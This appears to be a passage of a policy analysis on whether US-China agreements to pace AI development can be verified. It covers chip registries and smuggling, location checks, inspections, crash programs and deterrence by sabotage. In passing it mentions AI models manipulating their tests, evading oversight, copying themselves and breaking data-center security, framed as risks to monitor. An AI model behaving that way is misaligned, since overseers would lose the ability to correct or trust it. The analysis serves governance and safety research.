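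They disagree even more about what verification has to achieve. Harack and colleagues want a system that protects military and commercial secrets and still works if training spreads to small sites, and they conclude that it doesn't exist yet. Choussat and Khoja drop the requirement to protect secrets. They argue that inspectors would reveal little more, because China can already steal American companies' secrets and any company racing ahead would lose them anyway. Both conclusions can be true, since inspections could begin soon if they were allowed to expose secrets, but a way to protect those secrets needs years of work.

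The argument about theft is weaker than it looks, though, because an inspector with full access could learn more than a spy. The inspector could ask engineers to explain material that a spy might misunderstand or never reach, and would also see customers' data and possibly military work. A government might therefore tolerate some espionage and still refuse to hand over everything. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties choose a few claims to check and keep their models, training data and customer data hidden. That would be easier to accept, but it needs some of the unfinished tools, such as network taps and a way to prove that a chip's memory has been erased.

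### The five meanings of "unverifiable"

The claim that nobody could detect a violation is false in general, because detection depends on what the agreement forbids. Inspectors with full access could probably detect a large forbidden run at a declared site, and a site big enough to break a limit of 10^27 operations within a year would be hard to hide. But nobody could detect a hidden cluster of 100 chips, or therefore much small-scale research.

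It is unclear whether a violation would be detected early enough to stop it. A declared cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours if its owner expelled the inspectors. The inspectors would know at once, but other countries would have to respond before the new model gave its owner a decisive advantage, and nobody knows how long that would take. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in place makes breakout faster. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but every country would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

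The verification studies can't show whether anyone would punish a violator. Better evidence would make punishment easier to justify, but evidence alone didn't bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty.

The objection that inspectors would learn secrets holds for now, because the methods that could check a cluster's work today either expose a great deal of secret information or require the owner to turn the cluster off. A plausible technical solution exists, but a government that signed an agreement this month couldn't rely on it.

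Some verification tools could be ready much sooner than others. Governments could begin inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs within months. Harack and colleagues estimate that tools that protect secrets would need about five years of serious work, while Goldstein reports that AI beyond human control might be two years away. Governments that wait for those tools may therefore wait too long. Those willing to accept intrusive inspection or a partial shutdown could begin an agreement without the tools and develop them during the pause.

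## How the three strategies affect the chance of verification

How well anyone could verify an AI agreement depends partly on what governments do before they sign one. A government that thinks verification is impossible may choose a strategy that makes it harder, for example by giving its rival reasons to hide chips. All three strategies could make verification harder, but each would also help inspectors in some way.

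### Export controls

To enforce export controls, the United States has to find out where chips go, and inspectors verifying an AI agreement would need the same information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, recommends that the Commerce Department keep a registry of AI chips based on what chipmakers know about their customers. It also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to check where chips are.

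Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* describes how a location check could work. Servers in known places send a signal to the chip and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometers from the server. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away. A smuggled chip in China therefore couldn't pass for one in Malaysia, unless its owner extracted its secret key and used it on a device there. Inspectors could use the same check on a declared stock of chips, if China trusted it.

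Controls on chipmaking equipment help inspectors in another way, by limiting how many AI chips China can make and therefore how many it could keep off a register. Fist and colleagues credit these controls with a 50- to 100-fold American advantage over China in producing AI computing power. Chhabra told the Senate that countries can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but that a full set of chipmaking equipment is exceptionally hard to replace.

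Controls on the chips themselves have a less certain effect because so many chips get through. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have only about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, despite the much larger advantage in production. China also gets chips through approved sales, smuggling, cloud services, and foreign factories that may be supplying disguised Chinese customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

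Customs records give an idea of the scale of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's draft agreement. This is a rough upper figure, since part of the money would pay for the rest of the server. The chips probably went to many buyers, but 100,000 H100s in one place could break a limit of 10^27 operations in ten months.

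The same records show that smugglers leave traces. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that the research group C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three likely smuggling routes into China, one of them through universities. Such research can show that chips reached China, but not necessarily which building they are in.

A registry could also list the wrong owner. Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found Chinese ownership behind at least two of Nvidia's customers in California. Even government approval doesn't guarantee a genuine buyer. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce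 Department approved sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant.

Smuggling would also discourage honest declarations. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips might expose its suppliers to prosecution. An agreement could offer an amnesty, but the US government would then have to forgive people it had spent years pursuing.

Controls may also push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. According to Mills, Chinese companies had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Chhabra says China had already been investing in its own chips for more than a decade, but the controls gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to choose them. Inspectors could count chips at a Chinese factory just as they could at a Taiwanese one, but they would need Beijing's consent, whereas the United States and its allies can already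 audit the companies that supply Nvidia.

Tight controls on equipment are therefore better for verification than leaky controls on chips. Cutting off Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud computing could even make their training harder to monitor. The White House says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. The operator of a Thai data center keeps records, and the Thai government might admit inspectors. If Moonshot lost access and turned to smuggled chips in China, its training might be slower but would also be less visible.

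### A crash program

A crash program would leave fewer places to inspect. A state project might move most of the work of about a dozen American laboratories into a few large facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a compound built for this purpose to be "easily observed by satellite". A government that ran the facilities could also admit inspectors without first persuading a dozen companies.

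But it would have less reason to want them there. The more military work a site does, the more an inspector might learn about a country's defenses, which makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security harder to resolve. Secrecy would also weaken the methods that rely on people. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, so interviews with them would have revealed little. Employees of a classified AI project might know more, but they could go to prison for reporting a violation to a foreign inspector.

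Strong security can also conflict with verification equipment. Fist and colleagues want the government to build one data center secure enough to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services, and another to demonstrate verification. The two would be separate because some verification devices could give spies, disloyal employees or the AI models another way to break security. But they would build as much verification into the secure site as they safely could. No commercial data center is close to being secure enough to resist those services, so there is still time to design for both security and verification.

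A crash program could even develop verification tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project include a team to develop technology for checking international agreements and to work with other countries on standards.

Private laboratories are becoming slightly more open. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Like embedded evaluators, these auditors can't verify a treaty, but a classified project would probably end even this limited outside scrutiny or hide the results.

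A crash program could therefore make verification easier or harder, depending on the agreement. It could make a limit on the number or size of large data centers easier to check. But most pacing agreements would restrict what happens inside data centers, and the program's secrecy would have the larger effect there, making compliance harder to verify. The United States would also struggle to demand access to Chinese sites if it refused access to its own, a problem it faced in the INF negotiations.

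### Threats of sabotage

Under MAIM, a country might hide its data centers, bury them or split them into smaller ones, because a declared list of them could also serve as a list of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, however, that countries that want the benefits of more capable AI will accept verification because it lowers the risk of sabotage.

A simple calculation shows when each prediction holds. Suppose a country is deciding whether to declare a data center and admit inspectors. Let a be the chance that a rival attacks the declared site, and h the chance that the rival finds and attacks it if the country hides it. Let L be the loss from an attack and C the cost of hiding. Declaring the site costs aL on average, and hiding it costs hL + C. The country does better to declare it when

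a < h + C/L

The table assumes that C is 5% of L. The other numbers are also invented.

| Data center | Chance of attack if declared (a) | Chance of attack if hidden (h) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, permitted; rival usually spares inspected sites | 5% | 60% | Declare |
| Small, permitted; rival usually spares inspected sites | 5% | 2% | Declare, narrowly |
| Large, permitted; rival might strike inspected sites in a crisis | 20% | 60% | Declare |
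| Small, permitted; rival might strike inspected sites in a crisis | 20% | 2% | Hide |
| Large, forbidden | 100% | 60% | Hide |

Large permitted data centers are so hard to hide that their owners may as well be open about them. The threat harms verification most at small sites, which inspectors already have the most trouble finding. A country might also divide a large site into several small ones, especially if training across multiple sites becomes more efficient. Burying a large site is slow and expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult.

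The history of nuclear inspections offers evidence for both predictions. Iraq let United Nations inspectors return in late 2002 under the threat of an American invasion, so a threat of force can open sites to inspection. But in 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was subject to international inspection, and Iraq turned to a secret enrichment program that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

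These cases suggest that threats can help verification as long as countries believe passing an inspection will protect them. A single attack on an inspected site could destroy that belief. Governments that want MAIM to lead to inspections would therefore need to agree early on what inspectors must find before anyone may attack. Building data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would also help inspectors a little, because satellites can pick out an isolated site more easily than one in an industrial district.

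### Who is building the tools

Verification tools that protect secrets may take five years of serious work to develop. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification, and that none of the technology is mature.

Philanthropists have paid for some of the research. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, invited proposals for hardware that could verify how people use AI chips, and named a treaty between the United States and China as one possible use. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total. Fist and colleagues say that a single rack of the latest AI hardware can cost over $3 million, so $10 million might have bought three. They think an ideal cluster for testing verification tools would cost tens of millions of dollars.

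ARIA, a British government research agency, has offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools that let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely. The grants cover verification between agents. They aren't meant for checking treaties, but the work may produce methods that are useful for it.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. By August, over 1,300 people had signed, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

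The petition's signers aren't yet asking any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the lack of verification mechanisms as a reason to reject a moratorium, but the signers want to build tools to fill much the same gap. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The commitments the White House published in December cover safety inside American companies and include no work on international verification.

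Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to fund the work. It would run a contest where teams each get a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would expose weaknesses that a laboratory test might miss, though the teams would be less capable than a real intelligence service.

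They admit that American government involvement could make other countries trust the tools less, but they think starting quickly is more important. This could cause delays later, because a tool that China won't accept can't verify an agreement with China. They suggest that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they would accept. Despite the race, Chinese and Western researchers are already writing about verification together.

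Most of the money spent on racing buys chips, power and researchers, and does nothing for verification. Some of it does help, because companies need tamper-resistant hardware to protect their models from theft, and inspectors need it too. Intelligence agencies that track Chinese chips to enforce export controls could also use that information to check a treaty. But these projects don't give two distrustful governments a way to confirm what a cluster is doing without seeing each other's secrets.

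A government can fund verification research while it continues to compete. In 1959, when the United States was still building up its nuclear arsenal, the Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. Four years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and Vela satellites helped to monitor it. Fist and colleagues want the agency, now called DARPA, to start a similar program for AI.

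## What remains of each strategy if verification works

If the United States and China could detect any serious violation of an AI agreement early enough to respond, each of the three strategies would lose one argument in its favor, but its supporters would still have others. The two governments might not sign an agreement even then. They would have to settle who would punish a violator, which country would be ahead once the limit took effect, and whether they wanted a limit at all.

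### What each strategy would lose

**Keeping democracies ahead.** This strategy assumes that China will develop AI at full speed even if democracies slow down. If verification worked, China might agree to slow down, and the United States could check that it had. Democracies would then have less reason to hurry. Amodei in effect accepted this in February, when he was open to a slowdown that both sides could verify and enforce. His premises about how the Chinese government would use AI and how much China depends on foreign chips would still hold. They support denying China advanced chips whether or not American companies slow down.

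The United States could also bargain with its lead, but this conflicts with the lead's original purpose. If it restricts chips to keep powerful AI away from an authoritarian government, it can't also offer to lift the restrictions. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes a choice between making deals over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and calls a middle path more likely. A middle path may be the worst position for bargaining, because China would offer little for relief from controls that its companies can already get around.

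**A crash program.** Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because breakout would be too easy. Timely detection would answer that objection, as long as other countries responded to what they detected. Harris and Harris would have the monitoring tools they were waiting for. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission never used the claim that agreements cannot be verified, so working verification would not weaken its recommendation.

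Some people would still want to win the race to AGI. Michael Kuiken, who suggested the program to the Commission, wants the American government to have AGI, and a verified agreement that nobody builds it wouldn't give him that. But those who want to win have to show that winning is worth the risk. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that neither country would automatically dominate the other by building AGI. The country that built it would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might prove too expensive or unworkable. If that is right, the case for a crash program is weaker whether or not verification works.

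Verification could even help a crash program in its last stage. Aschenbrenner wants a victorious United States to promise China that it won't interfere in Chinese affairs, but China has little reason to believe that promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI could make such promises credible. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how its AI systems should behave, then let those countries verify that the systems follow it. Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether they do. Current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior, and nobody yet knows how to verify that behavior across borders.

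**Deterrence by sabotage.** Hendrycks and colleagues would lose one of their reasons for rejecting a voluntary moratorium, but would still believe that states break treaties not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to delay dangerous projects for some years, "until states can transition to a more verifiably stable deterrence regime". They also call transparency, verification and an agreed ladder of responses the scaffolding for enforceable agreements.

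If verification worked, states could threaten sabotage as the penalty for breaking a treaty. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would have to change their plans less than anyone else, because they already expect it to develop this way. The threat would also deter better than it does now, because inspectors would reduce mistaken attacks.

### Who would punish a violator

Detection deters nobody if no one acts on it. The earlier condition for deterring a cheat, p ≥ G / (G + L), assumed that a penalty always followed timely detection. Now let e be the chance that other countries do impose the penalty once they know. The cheater suffers only if both things happen, so the condition becomes

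pe ≥ G / (G + L)

If G is 9 and L is 6, pe must be at least 60%. Even with perfect detection, a potential cheater must see at least a 60% chance that others will respond in order to be deterred. If inspectors catch only 80% of violations in time, the required chance of a response rises to 75%. Better inspection makes the politicians' task easier, but they must still convince a rival that they would act.

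*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to disrupt a violator's program by force. But it adds that leaders who feared AI enough to limit their own programs would probably also fear it enough to enforce the limit. That is plausible if the penalty is sabotage or sanctions, but less so if it is a return to racing, because in Gan's model a government that cares greatly about survival may prefer to keep waiting. An agreement built on fear of AI therefore needs penalties that don't restart the race, such as cutting off the violator's chip supply or disabling the forbidden project.

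Enforcement also depends on how many countries have to take part. *The Closing Window* notes that the United States and China are the main developers of AI and also the dominant powers, so each could bring its allies into an agreement. This would be harder if frontier development spread to more countries or if fewer countries sided clearly with one of the two. A war between the United States and China could end even basic diplomacy and would give both a reason to build more advanced AI.

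### Who would be ahead

If the United States and China stopped improving their models on the same day, and the United States was six months ahead, it would still be six months ahead when the pause ended. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, October 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Better inspection doesn't resolve this objection and may strengthen it, because China would have no chance of catching up in secret.

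The great powers faced the same problem when they limited battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Japan accepted, partly because the other two agreed not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific islands. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Other countries could count Japanese battleships well enough, but Japan left because its leaders no longer accepted a lower rank.

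In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier proposed a way for neither country to come second. They called AI disarmament "a nonstarter". A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures, inventions and wealth that it might bring. They suggested merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The joint laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it for each country, and the two countries would have roughly equal computing power to run it.

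They recognized that either government might secretly build a better model of its own. They proposed giving the joint laboratory so much talent and money that it would stay the best in the world. However, each government would still want evidence that the other had no better laboratory hidden away. Inspectors would have to look for hidden clusters of chips, much as they would under a pause.

The October 2026 article recommends pressure. It says that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A simple example shows when pressure could work, and when China might accept second place without it. Suppose that survival is worth 1 to the Chinese government and full control of advanced AI is worth another 1. Let d be the risk of disaster and s the share of control that China expects to have. The expected value of an outcome is then

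(1 − d)(1 + s)

The table assumes perfect verification and a 10% risk of disaster under a deal. The other numbers are invented too.

| Risk if both race | China's share if both race | China's share under a deal | Value of racing | Value of a deal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.90 | Deal |
| 15% | 30% | 0% | 1.11 | 0.90 | Race |
| 15% | 30% | 25% | 1.11 | 1.13 | Deal, narrowly |
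| 15% | 5% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.90 | Deal, narrowly |

In the first row, China fears the race so much that it accepts a deal with no share of control. Goldstein and Salib's claim holds in the second row, where China thinks the race is only slightly more dangerous than the deal. The third row shows the effect of better terms, and the fourth shows the effect of throttling, which makes racing less promising.

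One way to improve the terms is to set a ceiling instead of freezing both countries where they are. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A country that was behind in 2029 could catch up before the pause began. The United States would give up some or all of its lead, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner would both find hard to accept.

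Governments could also make a deal more valuable to both sides, and secret progress less tempting, by carrying out safety research. If both do the same amount and can verify that the other is doing so, the pause in Gan's main example can last about 25 months instead of 19.

### Whether throttling would work

The United States could threaten to restrict China's supply of chips or its wider trade. Chips are the more natural target, since they affect how well China can race. But the threat is weaker if China is learning to do without them. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* records that in 2025 China's internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips. The United States has also carried out much of the threat already, and further controls would hurt China less if smuggling continued.

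A threat to wider trade would cover more of the Chinese economy, but China could retaliate. ChinaFile quotes a Reuters report that American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales to China while trade talks were stalled. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how both governments rapidly escalated trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage to preserve the truce. Chinese leaders may therefore doubt that Washington would keep up the pressure for the sake of an AI agreement.

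Throttling also risks confirming China's suspicions about safety talks. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest so that nobody uses the worst dangers of AI as bargaining chips, whereas Goldstein and Salib's plan would deliberately connect the two.

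These objections don't rule out pressure. China accepted trade negotiations while both countries were threatening each other, and the table shows why a threat might change a close decision. But pressure would work best alongside better terms. China has to believe that the United States will end the pressure once China complies, or it has no reason to sign.

### A pact without trust

Wagman, the former financial-crime regulator, would have the two governments agree in advance on when to slow down, rather than negotiate over the speed of AI. Because waiting for a dangerous ability to appear could be too late, they would choose warning signs that one was approaching faster than the safeguards could keep up. They would also decide which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared.

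Wagman's possible warning signs include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual growth in the use of computing power;
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what AI systems are doing.

The United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI, and Wagman doesn't think they have to. Neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight or enable a biological attack. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The Center for American Progress also thinks an agreement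 requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. It warns, however, that important groups may not take pacing seriously until at least one of the governments makes it a priority or treats it as possible.

This kind of pact would affect the leading country first, because its models would normally show the warning signs first. China might therefore like it better than a freeze, and the United States might like it less. If American laboratories had to slow down while Chinese ones were still below the threshold, China could catch up to the threshold without breaking the pact.

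A pact without trust would still need verification, and Wagman's proposal would be harder to verify than a ceiling on computing power because most of the warning signs would appear inside the laboratory. Inspectors might notice unusual growth in computing power from outside, but they would need the laboratory's internal records to learn how much research AI was doing or whether a model had tried to manipulate a test. Governments would also argue about what counted as "rapid" or "unusual". The proposal is still more realistic than a permanent speed limit for governments that want AI's benefits but fear a catastrophe.

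### What Chinese analysts and officials object to

Chinese analysts also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, but they worry about American laboratories. Fudan University's AI governance center published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) in response to Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement. The paper argues that companies can train models covertly in private data centers, that models change faster than governments can negotiate, and that thousands of startups, universities and open-source developers would fall outside an agreement among the leading companies. It concludes that a synchronized pause lacks "the structural conditions necessary for implementation".

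On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would put advanced AI on its classified networks. The Fudan analysts cite this as an example of secret AI work and take it as a sign that leading research is moving to places that outsiders can't examine. American strategists say much the same about China.

Working verification would answer that worry, but the Fudan analysts also question Anthropic's motives. They point out that the company called for a pause three days after it confidentially filed to go public, and that its most recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. A pause would protect the company's position by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Inspecting data centers could not show whether Anthropic proposed the pause for safety or for profit.

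Other Chinese commentators think that American supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, quotes Chinese experts who hold this view and call for coordination among major economies and open, inclusive governance. Amodei's proposal lends some support to their view of American motives, since it combines slower development with tighter controls on chips.

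Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange between a writer and a counterpart in Beijing. The writer said that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this hadn't ended well for the Soviet Union. One remark proves little, but it suggests why China might want to know how an agreement would affect the balance of power before discussing how to verify it.

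State media and university commentaries don't reveal what Xi Jinping would accept in private, and some are more hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the two leaders' meeting in Beijing in May helped put AI on a more pragmatic footing. The Chinese objections are mostly about who gains from a limit and why Americans are proposing it, so better terms might answer them even though better inspection could not.

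### What the governments discussed in 2026

Before the September summit in Washington, few observers expected an agreement to slow AI development. Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready for one but they had plenty to talk about. Campbell thought in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026) that the two presidents might at least cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

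The summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each government would tell the other. Neither article reports any discussion of verification. A government could still use the channel one day to ask about a suspicious data center before accusing anyone of cheating.

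American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for joint work on safety and announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. The accord does not include China, so it offers no way to verify what Chinese laboratories do. The refusal fits Trump's earlier statement, reported by Berkowitz, that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

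The two governments planned to hold the next exchange in the dialogue no later than November. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, adds that they promised to meet again in China within two months of the summit. The dialogue's announced purpose, an exchange of views on risks and benefits, could include verification but doesn't require it.

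García Herrero also points out that the rest of the world, including Europe, has no part in the conversation. Another government could still propose international rules on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks of AI companies. The checks would come closer to verification than anything in the September announcement, though it is much easier to arrange to check a company's safety practices than to inspect a rival's laboratories. The proposal would need American support, but Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

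Most of the reasons American officials give in public for avoiding a limit have little to do with verification, and better inspection wouldn't change the mind of an official who simply wants to win. Qi quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and Bessent as saying that it was important to stay ahead. García Herrero concludes from the September meeting that neither government intends to slow down.

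Verification could help indirectly, because governments may not seriously consider a limit while they assume that nobody could check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that effective verification could catalyze agreements, as it has in the past. But it doesn't guarantee one. In Gan's model, both countries can gain from a verified pause, yet racing is also a stable outcome. If each expects the other to race, neither has a reason to stop first, so someone has to change those expectations before there can be a pause to verify.

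### If verification is impossible

If instead nobody could ever verify an AI agreement, a treaty that required large sacrifices would be hard to defend, but none of the three strategies would automatically be right.

MAIM might be impossible too, because if China could hide a dangerous project from every inspector, satellite and spy, the United States wouldn't know when to sabotage it. MAIM could work only if verification failed for some other reason, such as China refusing to admit inspectors while American spies could still see what it was doing.

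If AI agreements couldn't be verified, a treaty would be less attractive, but racing would be no safer. A crash program would still have to avoid losing control of its AI and provoking an attack. Aschenbrenner wants the race to end with a victorious United States offering China a deal. If nobody could verify that deal either, the United States would have to dominate China indefinitely or accept that China might secretly build superintelligence later.

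The democratic lead strategy would hold up best if verification works, because export controls don't need China's agreement. But it leaves open how fast American companies should go, and they could use part of their lead to slow down without any promise from China. In Gan's calibration, a follower that is six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. MIRI's estimate for a unilateral American pause is only about six months, so a cautious government shouldn't count on 12.

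Gan also finds a danger in unilateral restraint. Some rules reduce the leader's own chance of catastrophe but increase the world's chance of one, because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable. The follower can then catch up, so that two countries are developing very dangerous systems instead of one. Spreading the delay over the whole period partly avoids this problem. So the United States could slow down alone for a while, but it would have to choose the timing carefully.

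A government can adopt inexpensive safety rules whether or not it can verify what Chinese laboratories are doing, and many such rules would slow AI development much less than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside safety audits and location checks for chips would cost perhaps another 1% on top of the bills now under discussion. It adds that most people who want to stop AI progress want a mutual pause. Even the campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for an international treaty that China would sign. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the idea of a race leads countries to drop rules at home and accept only weak commitments abroad, and questions whether this makes them any more secure.

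Countries can also exchange promises that nobody verifies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from Presidents Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. An inspector could hardly confirm this without seeing the countries' most secret systems. But neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise may hold anyway.

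Biological weapons are a less reassuring example. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before any treaty required the United States to do so, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its program to employ tens of thousands of people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites the convention to argue that treaties on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

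A promise not to build superintelligence would resemble the Lima agreement if both governments believed superintelligence would escape their control, but the biological weapons treaty if either thought it could benefit from cheating. The United States survived Soviet cheating on that treaty partly because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If superintelligence were as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, there might be no way to deter a country that built it in secret.
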